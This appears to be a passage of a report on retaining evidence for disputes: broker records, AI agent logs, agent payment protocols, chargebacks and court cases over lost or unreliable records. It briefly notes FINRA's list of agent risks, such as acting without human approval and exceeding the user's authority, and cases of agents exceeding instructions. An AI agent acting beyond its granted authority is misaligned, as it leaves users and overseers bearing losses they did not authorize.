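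Who should run the trail is still in dispute. In November 2026 the SEC proposed to take it over from the 29 exchanges and associations responsible for it and to fund it through Congress. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) reports that firms would keep submitting substantially the same data and that comments are due by 25 January 2027. The change would relieve the industry of the cost but give the government direct control of the market's trading records.

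### Messages on personal phones

Brokers also have to keep their business messages, but for years many did not. Employees discussed business by text and WhatsApp on their own phones, and their firms could not archive those messages. In the first large case, in December 2021, JPMorgan's brokerage arm agreed to pay the SEC $125 million. The SEC found that managing directors and senior supervisors, who were supposed to enforce the rule, had broken it too.

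The campaign grew to more than 90 cases and $2.2 billion in penalties, according to Nicholson in *SIFMA Urges SEC to Modernize Off-Channel Communications Rules*. The average was about $24 million a case, excluding fines from the derivatives regulator. The SEC last announced such cases in January 2025, against nine investment advisers and three broker-dealers.

By 2026 the SEC had changed direction. Its chairman, Paul Atkins, told Congress that the agency was examining its expectations for digital messages, according to Reed Smith's *SEC signals modernization of off-channel communications, e-delivery rules*. ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026) reported that the SEC had put two record-keeping proposals on its agenda for October. One would clarify or remove the test of whether a message relates to the broker's "business as such". The ICI, the fund industry's trade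 body, welcomed the change in *SEC Should Adapt Off-Channel Communications Rules for 21st Century* (2026) and called the earlier penalties vastly disproportionate.

The record-keeping duty remained. In February 2026 a federal court in Illinois considered Arete Wealth Management's argument that the phrase "business as such" was too vague to enforce and that some of the firm's texts fell outside it. Diamond and Sheridan note that the argument failed.

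The mandate seems to have worked much better where the action itself produced a record than where people could just as easily use an unrecorded channel. Employees at some of the most closely regulated firms in the world ignored it, but the cases concerned messages, not missing trades. A broker's systems record nearly any purchase of shares on an exchange, but its employees can easily use a phone to send messages that the firm doesn't record.

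The number of cases is a poor measure of how common the evasion was, because it depends on how many firms the SEC investigated, and messages that weren't kept can't be counted directly. The lack of new cases after January 2025 reflects the SEC's priorities more than employees' habits.

An agent's payment is more like a trade. If the agent can pay only through one gateway, the gateway will record each payment automatically. The instructions behind the payment are more like the messages, because an employee who finds the approved agent slow can paste the same request into a personal chatbot, and the firm will have no record of it.

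### How regulators treat prompts and agents

FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) lists risks of AI agents, including acting without human approval, exceeding the user's authority, and reasoning through so many steps that outcomes become hard to trace. It suggests that firms consider how to track an agent's actions and decisions. For generative AI more broadly, it says monitoring may include storing prompt and output logs and recording which model version the firm used and when.

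None of this is a new duty. Archive Intel, which sells archiving software, points out that much of the commentary about FINRA extending record-keeping to prompts is based on that single sentence, which is a suggestion. FINRA does treat a chatbot's messages to investors as the firm's own communications, so the firm has to keep them.

As of July 2026, neither the SEC nor FINRA had said whether internal prompts and outputs count as records, according to Duane Morris' *AI and Broker-Dealer Compliance* (2026). Diamond and Sheridan present arguments on both sides. A prompt may be only a command to a machine, like a search query or a spreadsheet formula, which brokers don't keep as communications. But a prompt also goes to an outside company, reads like a message, and can show how the firm reached a decision. Their example is a compliance officer who has ChatGPT write a supervisory procedure and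 keeps neither the prompts nor the replies. If the procedure turns out to be defective, FINRA has no way to see how it was produced.

This uncertainty matters less for an agent's final actions. Securities lawyers and compliance executives quoted in PYMNTS's *AI Recordkeeping Raises Compliance Questions for Financial Services Firms* (2026) say existing rules generally apply whether a person or an AI system did the work. If an agent buys shares for a customer, the trade belongs on the blotter, and if it emails the customer, the email is a business message. The uncertainty is mainly about the prompts, tool results and model replies that turned the customer's words into an order. A tribunal would need those records to decide whether the agent misunderstood the customer.

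In *AI compliance* (Diana, Craparo and colleagues, 2026), a discussion among lawyers and an archiving company, Diana says that most financial institutions are accepting more risk than usual to avoid delaying the use of AI. Some keep their employees' exchanges with Microsoft's Copilot for longer than usual inside Microsoft's own system, without moving them to a write-once archive. The material would at least exist if a regulator later decided that it was a record. Cruz, who works for the archiving company, warns that more employees may turn to unapproved tools if their firm has no way of capturing AI use.

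The industry objects mainly to the volume of records it must keep. SIFMA's *Data Supporting the Modernization of the Communications Retention Requirements* (2026) reports that large firms retained 28 million communications on one typical weekday. Annual storage costs at brokers ranged from $80,000 to about $37 million. Even where they had a policy for destroying documents, 44% of firms had not permanently deleted messages they had decided they didn't need to keep, because they were more afraid of deleting something than of paying to store it.

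The survey was small and informal, and SIFMA was using it to argue for narrower rules. Its claim that large firms keep over 1 trillion communications a year is wrong on its own figures:

28 million × 250 working days = 7 billion.

That is about 140 times smaller. If a firm of this size paid the $37 million bill, it spent about half a cent per message on storage. Searching and reviewing the messages in a lawsuit could easily cost more than storing them.

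SIFMA's complaint that firms keep too much is more persuasive. A firm that saves everything because it doesn't know what the rule covers holds more personal data than it needs, and its lawyers have more to read. But a narrower rule can lead firms to discard useful evidence. For example, SIFMA has asked the SEC to exclude AI-generated meeting transcripts. In the Wirecard lawsuit, an accurate transcript of the 2016 meeting might have decided the case.

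### What would carry over to agents

An ordinary firm could adopt several of these practices without a regulator requiring it. It could keep the instruction and the grant for as long as the payment record, save each version of its purchasing policy, and send every payment through a gateway that keeps its own log. Most of this would cost little, because the firm would only be storing a few fields and some old documents.

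The pressure that makes brokers comply is harder to copy. SEC and FINRA staff can demand a broker's records at any time, even when no one has complained, and a broker that fails to produce them risks its licence. In the supplier dispute, the first person to ask the manufacturing firm for its agent log might be the supplier's lawyer in 2030.

The earlier cost model shows how much routine inspection could change. An operator that didn't know whether its agent had done anything wrong, and whose courts ignored missing logs, expected to lose £1,575 by keeping its log and £250 by deleting it. Suppose an inspector had a 5% chance of checking for that log and could fine the operator if it was missing. The fine would need to exceed

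(£1,575 − £250) / 0.05 = £26,500

to make keeping the log the cheaper choice. No court would have to infer anything from the missing log, and the inspector wouldn't need to know whether the agent had caused any harm.

Inspecting records on the scale that finance does takes a lot of work, though. PolicyRisk's *SEC Keeps Broker Record Rules Amid Fewer Firms* reports an SEC estimate that complying with Rule 17a-4 takes about 10 million hours a year, or roughly $780 million at the estimate's rate of $78 an hour, not counting the cost of examiners. Trades also come in standard forms with few fields, which makes it possible to link millions of reports automatically. A common format would be much harder to agree on for agents, which book travel, edit databases and write to customers.

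Payments are probably the best place to start, since banks and card networks already record them in standard formats. For other actions, an insurer or a large customer could require an operator to keep logs and let an auditor check them. An operator with missing logs might lose its insurance or its contract, though neither the insurer nor the customer could take away a licence.

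## Payment disputes and purchases made by agents

Visa alone processed 106 million disputes in 2025, 35% more than in 2019 and more than courts could ever hear (Digital Commerce 360, 2026). Card networks and banks therefore set short deadlines, ask for standard evidence and decide in advance who loses if nobody sends any. Their rules assume that a person chose what to buy, but agents now make some of the purchases.

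### A card chargeback, step by step

A chargeback is a refund that the card network forces on a merchant. The buyer first complains to the issuer, the bank that supplied the card. Most Visa cardholders have 120 days to complain from when the payment was processed, according to Chargeflow, which sells software for fighting chargebacks. If the complaint is about the goods, the 120 days can start at delivery instead.

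The issuer then gives the complaint a reason code. ChargebackStop's *Visa chargeback guide* describes four categories of code: fraud, authorization, processing errors and consumer disputes. The code determines which evidence matters. Under code 10.4, for suspected fraud in an online purchase, the merchant has to connect the cardholder with the order. Under 13.3, for goods that don't match their description, the merchant needs the product listing and proof of what it sent.

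The refund and usually a fee come out of the merchant's account. To get the money back, the merchant sends evidence through its own bank. Chargebacks911's *Visa Chargeback Rules* gives a deadline of 30 days, while the *Visa Chargeback Guide for Merchants For 2024* gives 20. The merchant's bank also needs time to review the evidence, so a careful merchant would plan for the shorter period.

If the merchant files nothing in a payment dispute, the buyer keeps the refund. ServiceNow's *Chargeback in Mastercard transaction disputes* (2026) explains that Mastercard first invites the merchant to give a refund or send evidence. If the merchant doesn't reply, it faces a formal chargeback. Missing records therefore hurt the merchant, whereas in court the buyer, who brought the complaint, would normally have to prove the case.

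A merchant with a 40% chance of recovering $95 should spend no more than $38 on its reply, so software has to be able to retrieve the evidence automatically. Either side can escalate the dispute until the network decides it, but the loser's fees can exceed the price of a pair of shoes. The network's decision doesn't prevent a lawsuit over the same purchase.

Under Visa's *Evolution of compelling evidence acquirer FAQ*, a merchant can answer a 10.4 dispute with two undisputed purchases made on the same card 120 to 365 days earlier. These must match the disputed purchase on details such as the internet address, device or delivery address, so a merchant that deletes order data after four months can't use this defence.

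Such a match is weaker evidence when an agent places the orders. If the internet address and device belong to the agent's provider, the match may show only that the same shopping service placed all three.

### Who must prove that a transfer was authorized

Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, if a case about a US consumer's liability for a debit card payment or bank transfer reaches court, the bank must prove either that the customer authorized the transfer or that the conditions for charging the customer for an unauthorized transfer are met. One condition is that the bank gave the customer certain disclosures beforehand, according to the regulation's text on eCFR.

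The customer's side of the bargain is to report problems quickly:

- A customer who reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of learning of the loss owes at most $50.
- A customer who takes longer can owe up to $500.
- A customer who leaves an unauthorized transfer on a statement unreported for 60 days can owe the full amount of later ones.

The last rule applies only if the bank can show that an earlier report would have prevented the later transfers, as Wolters Kluwer's *Consumer's Liability for Unauthorized Transfers* explains. Suppose a thief copies a customer's card details and takes $200 in March, and the bank sends the statement on 1 April. The thief takes another $900 on 15 June, and the customer reports both thefts in July. The customer gets the $200 back but may lose the $900.

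The bank normally has 10 business days to investigate. It can take up to 45 days, or 90 for debit card purchases, if it provisionally credits the account. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Error Resolution Procedures and Consumer Liability Limits for Unauthorized Electronic Fund Transfers* sets out the conditions for that credit. The bank must tell customers that they have a right to request the documents it used, according to a 2021 issue of Consumer Compliance Outlook. The employee and the supplier in the purchasing dispute have no such right to the firm's log.

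Regulation E, published as *Part 1005* by the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act. It requires banks to keep evidence of their compliance for at least two years. Customers generally have one year to sue under the Act, so the records should still exist if they do. But this evidence consists of things like disclosures and investigation files, and needn't include what a customer told a shopping agent, which the bank probably never saw.

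### Matching the time limit to the retention period

Customers of US stockbrokers usually take their disputes to arbitration run by FINRA. FINRA's *12206. Time Limits* bars arbitrators from hearing a claim more than six years after the event behind it. JD Supra's *Strickland v. Calton & Associates, FINRA Case #22-02233* describes a claim that an investor filed in September 2022 about two property investments. The panel dismissed it because the relevant events took place in mid-2014, more than eight years earlier. The rule still allows the investor to go to court, where other time limits apply.

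Because brokers can discard order tickets three years before their list of trades, a customer who claims in year five may be able to prove the trade but not the instruction. To avoid this, a rule-maker could set

minimum retention period = time to claim + time for the record-holder to learn of the claim.

If notice of an arbitration claim can take three months to arrive, brokers would have to keep the ticket for six years and three months. For a Visa purchase, the retention period would be 150 days, with 120 days to complain and 30 to respond, not counting any later rounds. A legal hold would then protect the records until the dispute ended.

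This works best when both periods start from the same event. For one investment, the Strickland panel counted from the purchase, but for the other it counted from a later event that let investors cash out. A firm that counts from the sale could therefore delete its records too early. If the time limit runs from the day the customer discovers the harm, the firm can't calculate an end date unless the law also sets a final cutoff.

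### What the user and the merchant sign

Google introduced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) to create evidence specific to purchases made by agents. It uses digitally signed permissions called mandates. The current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has a Checkout Mandate for what the agent may buy and a Payment Mandate for how it may pay.

When the user is present, the steps are roughly these:

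1. The merchant signs the checkout, which describes the order.
2. The user sees the checkout on a "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary software with no language model involved, and signs both mandates.
3. Each mandate is tied to a hash of the merchant's signed checkout, so nobody can later substitute a different order.
4. The merchant and its payment processor return receipts, each containing a hash of the mandate it answers.

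A user who will be absent when the agent buys something signs "open" mandates in advance, which contain limits and the agent's public key. The agent later signs "closed" mandates for a particular order, and the merchant and the payment companies check them against the limits. The open Payment Mandate can restrict the budget, payees and dates, according to Eco's *AP2 protocol explained*. The open Checkout Mandate can restrict the merchants and items, according to Eco's *AP2 Agent Payments Protocol explained*.

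This is much better evidence than a chat log, because the merchant can't alter what the user signed, and the user can't alter the merchant's terms. But a signature, like a grant, doesn't show what the user understood. The agent also writes the mandate, based on what it thinks the user wants, and both AP2 and the draft from Kasselman and colleagues leave that step out of scope.

The user may not have signed the mandate, because the specification lets a verifier accept a signature from an agent provider on an approved list instead of one made with the user's own credential. The mandate then records the provider's claim that the user agreed. A single company may also play all five roles in a purchase, in which case its records would be no more independent than an ordinary agent log.

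Storage is the other weak point. The agent and the merchant can supply the checkout records, while the agent, the credential provider, the card network and the payment processor can supply the payment records. AP2 sets no retention period for either. The payment companies need only a hash of the checkout, which protects the buyer's privacy but means that the bank can't see details such as the shoe size. If the merchant and the agent both delete the checkout, the bank has only the hash, and nobody can produce the original. The specification suggests that automatic retrieval by transaction number would be useful but doesn't define it.

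### The Visa, Mastercard and OpenAI–Stripe schemes

The other large schemes serve different purposes. Visa developed its Trusted Agent Protocol with the internet company Cloudflare to help merchants tell genuine agents from malicious bots. Visa also released a framework for automated purchases on 18 April 2026 (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026, *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions*).

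Mastercard and Google developed Verifiable Intent in March 2026. According to the news site AlgeriaTech, it links the consumer's identity, original instructions and the outcome in one tamper-resistant record. OpenAI and Stripe, a payment processor, maintain the Agentic Commerce Protocol. Its Shared Payment Token lets an agent pay without exposing the card details, according to Chargeflow, and can be limited to one seller, a set amount and a set time. Also in March 2026, OpenAI moved ChatGPT purchases toward merchants' own checkouts, which probably leaves more of the evidence with the merchants.

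| Scheme | What its record can prove | What it leaves open | Likely holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's AP2 | The signed limits, the order and the merchant's terms | Whether the limits match what the user meant | Agent, merchant and payment companies, each with a part |
| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | That a recognized agent contacted the merchant | What the user asked for | Merchant and agent provider |
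| Mastercard's Verifiable Intent | Who the user was, the instructions and the outcome | Whether the user understood, or a web page misled the agent | Companies handling the purchase |
| OpenAI–Stripe protocol | That the agent had permission to pay this seller | Whether the item was the right one | Merchant, OpenAI and Stripe |

TinyFish, a company that builds web agents, reports that Visa's rules provide for instructions set by the cardholder and for keeping an order confirmation for 120 days. The agent's reasoning is not preserved. If the 120 days run from the purchase, a buyer could complain on day 118 and the confirmation could be gone before the merchant replied. How long the Mastercard and OpenAI–Stripe records are kept probably depends on each company's own policy.

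### The wrong running shoes

Suppose an American user tells an agent to buy running shoes for under $100. The agent uses AP2 while the user is absent and pays $95 by credit card for a non-refundable pair. The shoes arrive in size 10, but the user wears a size 9.

| Issue | Record that decides it |
|---|---|
| Did the user allow a $95 payment? | Open Payment Mandate |
| Did the user ask for size 9? | Original chat |
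| Did the agent put the size in the limits? | Open Checkout Mandate |
| Which size did the agent order? | Merchant's signed checkout |
| Which size did the merchant send? | Packing record, and the shoes |
| Did the merchant disclose that it gave no refunds? | Signed checkout, if it includes the return terms, or a saved copy of the page |

The price limit is the easy part, because software outside the model can enforce it. In a demonstration that Neely describes, an agent allowed to give refunds under $25 completed one for $18, and the software stopped it from giving one for $40. But if delivery added $7, the total would be $102, so the mandate would have to specify whether the limit included delivery.

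If the signed checkout lists size 9, the merchant sent the wrong shoes. The user should win under code 13.3, regardless of the no-refund term. If the checkout lists size 10 but the open mandate required size 9, the merchant should have rejected the order. Its own copies of the two documents would show that it didn't.

Suppose the user asked for size 9 but the agent left the size out of the mandate. Every signature and hash is valid and the merchant delivered exactly what the agent ordered, but the shoes are the wrong size. The merchant would have a good defence to a chargeback. The user's better claim is against the agent's provider, and it depends on the original chat. If the user deleted that chat, the surviving records make it look as if the user never specified a size.

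The user may also have forgotten to mention a size. *Agents of Commerce*, an article from DeepLearning.AI about AP2's first version, describes an agent that asks a shoe buyer for a top price, size and color before the buyer authorizes the mandate. The chat would show whether the agent in this dispute asked for the size, but a tribunal would still have to decide whether it should have.

A merchant's page could mislead the agent too. A British size 9 is about a US men's 10, so "9" could appear in the instruction, the mandate and the checkout, and the shoes could still be the wrong size. Only a copy of the page that the agent read would show whether the shop had labelled the size clearly.

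A shopper's grounds for a dispute also depend on whether they paid by credit or debit card, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). US credit card law covers goods not delivered as agreed, while Regulation E, which applies to debit cards, mostly covers errors in the transfer itself. A debit card user who received the wrong size would have to rely on the card network's rules or the merchant's goodwill.

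### Whether an agent's purchase counts as authorized

Under Regulation E, a transfer is unauthorized if someone without actual authority made it and the customer got no benefit from it. But if the customer gave that person the card or login, the customer is responsible for that person's transfers until telling the bank that the permission has ended, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Billing Error Procedures*. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* explains that banks see an agent much like a person the customer has handed a card to. On that view, the customer authorized the agent's purchase.

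The comparison is imperfect because the exception refers to a person. Software isn't a person, although the company running it could be. The CFPB's official commentary also treats a transfer as unauthorized if a thief obtained the card or login through fraud. That would help a customer whose agent was hacked more than one whose agent made a bad choice.

Banks tried to limit their exposure in the autumn of 2026. Citi, Bank of America and JPMorgan restricted outside agents' access to customers' accounts in October, as Albu (2026) reports in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*. Officials privately welcomed this but thought the law might need clarifying. Song (2026) reports on the Korean news site Wikitree that Citi changed its terms in November to treat everything a customer's outside agent does as the customer's own act, even if the agent is hacked. Wells Fargo's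 *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* announced new terms on outside AI tools from 24 November, and the bank told customers they are responsible for AI agents, according to PYMNTS (2026).

These terms may protect the banks less than they appear to. A contract can't waive consumers' rights under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, so a bank that refused to refund a hacked customer would still have to prove that the transfer was authorized under the Act. Financial services lawyers expect agents to test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to litigation, according to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*.

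Consumer advocates would have someone else bear the loss. A New York enforcement attorney on the panel that PYMNTS covered said AI providers should pay when their software exceeds its instructions. Chargeflow reports that the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, asked the CFPB in March to update Regulation E so that people who use an approved agent keep their right to have errors corrected. According to Neely, an Australian parliamentary committee recommended in November that the law be able to hold people and companies accountable for tasks they give to agents.

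The Green Sheet, a payments trade magazine, describes a buyer disputing a sale even though nobody stole the card, the merchant made no mistake and the agent may have done exactly as authorized. Under the chargeback rules, the merchant still loses if it doesn't respond. The payment processor Checkout.com advises in *Chargebacks in agentic commerce* that the user's instructions, limits and approval be recorded before the agent buys anything. The merchant may have trouble doing this because the user's conversation with the agent takes place in someone else's software.

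American Express has promised to cover mistaken purchases by agents registered on its network, according to The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 warns of dispute risk gap in agentic payments*. The merchant and the user then don't have to argue over who bears the loss. But somebody still has to decide whether the purchase was a mistake, and for the running shoes that again means checking the chat to see whether the user asked for a size 9.

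## Court cases that turned on lost or unreliable records

Card networks decide in advance who loses when nobody sends any evidence, but in court the result can depend on why a record is missing and how far the judge trusts the records that remain. No court seems to have ruled yet on a missing log from an AI agent, so the best guides are lawsuits over other kinds of electronic records. In each of the three cases below, one side held most of the records.

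| Case | Record | Holder | Missing part | Who bore the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Epic v. Google* | Employees' chat messages | Google | Chats deleted after 24 hours | Google, once the jury learned of the deletion |
| *Benavides v. Tesla* | Data and video from a car before a crash | Tesla, and a computer in the car | The data, which Tesla said it didn't have | The victims' side for years, then Tesla if the verdict stands |
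| Post Office Horizon | Branch accounts, remote changes and known bugs | The Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu | Evidence of the bugs and remote changes | Hundreds of wrongly convicted people, and later taxpayers |

### When a US court can punish the loss of data

In US federal courts, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers lost electronic evidence. The rule creates no duty to keep anything. It relies on an older duty from case law, which begins when a party is in a lawsuit or should reasonably expect one. According to the Federal Judicial Center's *Amendments to the Federal Rules of Practice and Procedure* (2015), a judge has to find three things before imposing sanctions:

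- The party should have preserved the data because it anticipated litigation.
- It failed to take reasonable steps to do so.
- Nobody can restore the data or replace it from another source.

The last requirement makes outside copies important. If an operator loses its agent log but the model provider still has the same exchanges, the claimant can get them from the provider, and the rule doesn't apply to those exchanges.

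Once all three conditions are met, if the loss has harmed the other side's case, the judge may order measures "no greater than necessary" to cure the harm, such as letting the jury hear about the deletion. The judge must find that the party that lost the data intended to deprive its opponent of it before allowing an adverse inference, in which the judge or jury presumes that the data was unfavorable. The same finding is required before the judge can dismiss the case or enter judgment against that party.

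Some federal courts used to allow an adverse inference against a party that lost evidence through negligence. The article *Rule 37(e)* (2015) lists four circuits that had allowed it, and a fifth that had done so in at least one situation. The committee that drafted the 2015 rule reasoned that data lost through carelessness might have helped either side, including the one that lost it.

That reasoning is sound when careful and careless parties lose data equally often. But the earlier missing-log calculation put the chance of fault at 68% without assuming that anyone deleted a log on purpose. Without proof of intent, even a federal judge who accepted that figure could not tell a jury to presume the log was unfavorable.

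### Google's disappearing chats

Epic Games, which makes the video game *Fortnite*, sued Google in August 2020 over the rules of Google's app store. Google's employees often discussed business in an internal chat program. In a filing in its own case against Google, the Department of Justice described how the program worked. If a chat's history was on, Google generally kept the messages for 30 days to 18 months. If history was off, which was the default for every conversation between two people, the program permanently deleted the messages after 24 hours.

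Google automatically preserved the emails of employees covered by the legal hold. It told them to preserve relevant messages, but left each of them to decide which chats were relevant and to turn on history for those chats. Edelman's *Google Discovery Violations in Epic Games v. Google* documents Google's arguments that it had taken reasonable steps and that the plaintiffs could not explain why the chats would contain anything missing from its huge collection of emails and contracts.

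Judge James Donato rejected this in March 2023. Google could have turned chat history on for everyone under the hold, and some employees had asked colleagues to turn it off before discussing sensitive subjects. He found that Google intended to keep the chats out of the litigation. He also found that it had falsely assured the court it was preserving the relevant evidence, according to JD Supra's *Lessons Learned from Google Litigation*. Google had to pay the plaintiffs' costs of raising the issue, for which they requested more than $3 million.

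The more serious penalty came at the trial in December 2023, when the judge told the jurors they could infer that the deleted chats would have been unfavorable to Google. The jurors found for Epic on every claim. Nobody can tell how much the instruction contributed to the verdict, because the jury also saw many documents that Google had kept.

Judges can reach different results on the same conduct. In the Justice Department's case about Google's search business, Judge Amit Mehta criticized Google's deletion of employee chats in 2024 but imposed no sanction, because a sanction would not have changed his findings on liability. He decided the case without a jury and ruled against Google on the surviving evidence. A claimant with no other documents would have had a much greater need for the court to infer that the deleted chats were unfavorable to Google.

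### Whether routine deletion escapes the rule

Google lost because it kept deleting records after it was sued. The Boston Bar Association explains that Rule 37(e) doesn't apply to data lost before the duty to preserve arises, so an operator that deletes every agent log after 30 days may be in a much stronger position if nobody complains within that time.

The previous version of the rule protected routine deletion more explicitly. It normally barred sanctions for data lost through the "routine, good-faith operation" of a computer system, as quoted by the e-Discovery Team. The 2015 version dropped that sentence, but an operator that deletes early is still safe from sanctions. The table applies the current rule to a purchasing agent in the United States that keeps its logs for 30 days.

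| What happens | Duty to preserve at the time? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The log expires in April 2026 and the dispute begins in 2030 | No | No sanction |
| The supplier threatens to sue on day 20, and nobody remembers to stop the deletion | Yes | Measures to cure any prejudice, but no adverse inference |
| The supplier threatens to sue on day 20, and a manager lets the log expire to get rid of it | Yes | Adverse inference or worse |
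| The operator shortens the period because it expects lawsuits over its agent's mistakes | Possibly | Depends on how foreseeable the lawsuits were |

The chip maker Rambus, which held the shred days mentioned earlier, adopted its document policy while preparing to sue other manufacturers over its patents. In 2011, in a case against the chip maker Micron, an appeals court upheld a finding that Rambus had destroyed documents when litigation was already reasonably foreseeable. The trial judge later held the patents in that case unenforceable against Micron. A firm that designs a deletion program with particular opponents in mind therefore can't protect itself by calling the program routine.

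Few operators choose their retention settings with a particular opponent in mind. When a firm has simply accepted its vendor's 30-day default, Rule 37(e) does not help a claimant who discovers the problem years later.

Breaking a separate retention law might not change the outcome under Rule 37(e). According to the drafting committee's note, a party with another legal obligation to keep data does not necessarily have a duty to keep it for the lawsuit. For example, a regulator could fine a broker for losing an order ticket after a year, and the customer who needed that ticket could still get nothing under the rule.

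The supplier dispute would be in an English court, where the timing is similar. Once litigation is contemplated, lawyers must tell their clients to preserve relevant documents, including electronic ones that would otherwise be deleted on schedule. The directors would get that advice in 2030. English judges have more freedom than American ones to decide what to infer from missing records, but a firm whose log expired on an ordinary schedule four years earlier has an innocent explanation.

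### The crash data that Tesla said it did not have

In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent down to get it. The car went through a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, according to Electrek. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly hurt her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

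Shortly after the crash, the car had sent Tesla a "collision snapshot" of video and sensor data. It then marked its own copy for deletion. When lawyers for Angulo and the Benavides family asked for this material, Tesla said it did not have it.

The plaintiffs' experts obtained a copy of the memory in the car's Autopilot computer. The contents of a file marked for deletion often remain in memory until the computer reuses the space. *The Washington Post* reported in August 2025 that a hacker working with the experts found the data on that copy within minutes, along with confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot. Tesla then found the data on its own servers. It said it had made an honest mistake, while the plaintiffs accused it of hiding or losing the evidence.

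The jury reached its verdict in August 2025, more than six years after the crash. CBT News reports that the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and awarded $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo in compensation, plus $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had already settled. Tesla maintained that McGee alone was to blame.

Later rulings have gone against Tesla so far. In October 2025 the trial judge sanctioned the company for conduct in the case that she called "willful" and "deliberate", according to Electrek. In February 2026 she refused to overturn the verdict, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists Tesla's appeal as pending and includes a brief filed in July arguing that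 the punitive damages are excessive.

The recovered data probably helped the plaintiffs by showing what the car had detected and by making Tesla's account of its records look unreliable. But the jury gave no reasons, and there was other evidence. Trust in Tesla came up several times at the trial, including in an argument that the name Autopilot was misleading, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash case*.

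This kind of rescue depended on a physical computer that the plaintiffs could examine. Most agent logs are on servers that belong to the operator or a cloud company, which outsiders can't physically examine. After a provider has deleted its copy and reused the storage, even a skilled investigator may find nothing to recover. The supplier would have a better chance if the purchasing agent had run on the employee's laptop and somebody had kept it.

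### Horizon and the branch accounts

The Post Office scandal involved inaccurate records. From 1999 the Post Office installed Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in branches across the United Kingdom. Most branches are run by self-employed subpostmasters, whose contracts made them responsible for many cash shortfalls. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office demanded that the subpostmaster cover it, and often prosecuted them.

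According to the Law Gazette, more than 900 subpostmasters were convicted of theft, fraud or false accounting between 1999 and 2015 on evidence from the Post Office's Horizon accounting system. The Post Office prosecuted most of the cases itself, so the organization that claimed to have lost the money also investigated the loss and chose what evidence to disclose.

Bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls. In 2015, for example, a fault entered an £8,000 cash transfer four times at a branch in Dalmellington, Scotland, which left the accounts £24,000 out. Fujitsu's staff could also change branch accounts remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge, and some of the changes could look like the subpostmaster's own entries. The Post Office denied for years that this was possible.

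Fujitsu did keep better records, in a detailed audit store of what happened at each branch and a log of known errors. But subpostmasters could not search either, and in some prosecutions the Post Office never obtained the audit data.

The Post Office accused Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, of stealing about £74,000. Her defence asked repeatedly for data that might reveal a fault in Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, and got only part of it. Days before her trial in 2010, a Post Office lawyer received a report on a bug that affected branch balances, but the defence never saw it. The jury convicted her, and the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison.

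Some evidence about the problems with Horizon may have been destroyed on purpose. In 2013 a barrister wrote in advice to the Post Office that someone had given an instruction to shred the minutes of an internal call about the system. The Court of Appeal considered that advice eight years later.

The system was not examined properly until 555 claimants brought a group lawsuit. In December 2019 the High Court found that Horizon's bugs could cause shortfalls and that remote access was possible. The claimants settled for £57.75 million, but legal and funding costs took around £46 million, leaving each claimant a little over £20,000 on average. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, including Misra's, and Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in 2024.

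An operator's staff could cause the same problem on a smaller scale by adding entries to an agent log under an employee's name. A separate record kept by someone else could expose those entries, but the subpostmasters had no such record for most of their shortfalls.

### The presumption that computers work

Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 made computer records inadmissible in criminal cases in England and Wales unless the prosecution showed that the computer was working properly. The Post Office and others complained that good cases could fail on this technicality. In 1997 the Law Commission recommended repealing the section, and Parliament did so.

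Courts now apply a common-law presumption instead. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) says a computer is presumed to have been operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. That evidence is usually inside the system. Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out that a person without access to the computer is unlikely to have the evidence to rebut the presumption.

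It is uncertain how much the legal presumption that computers are reliable contributed to the Horizon convictions. According to a counterpoint on Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*, nobody is known to have quoted the presumption in a subpostmaster's case. It could still have had an effect, since lawyers who know that a printout will be accepted may not prepare to defend it. But the failure to disclose known bugs would have been just as damaging under the old law, because a Post Office witness could have told the court that Horizon was working.

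Reform has been slow. The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on the subject in January 2025. In March 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to remove the presumption (Hansard, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). Under the amendment, courts would have admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable. She withdrew it after discussions with the minister. Lord Arbuthnot, who has campaigned for the subpostmasters, had the impression that the minister wanted to deal with the problem through the Criminal Procedure Rules.

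The presumption therefore remained in place. Some other countries have stricter requirements. Arbuthnot cited a letter in which the minister said that France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and that Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols.

The government's difficulty is that nearly all evidence now comes from a computer, and a full technical inquiry into every text message would bring the courts to a halt. Chakrabarti's version tried to avoid that by exempting unchallenged evidence. It would still have needed rules on access to the systems themselves. Baroness Kidron asked in Hansard how anyone can challenge a system they can't examine.

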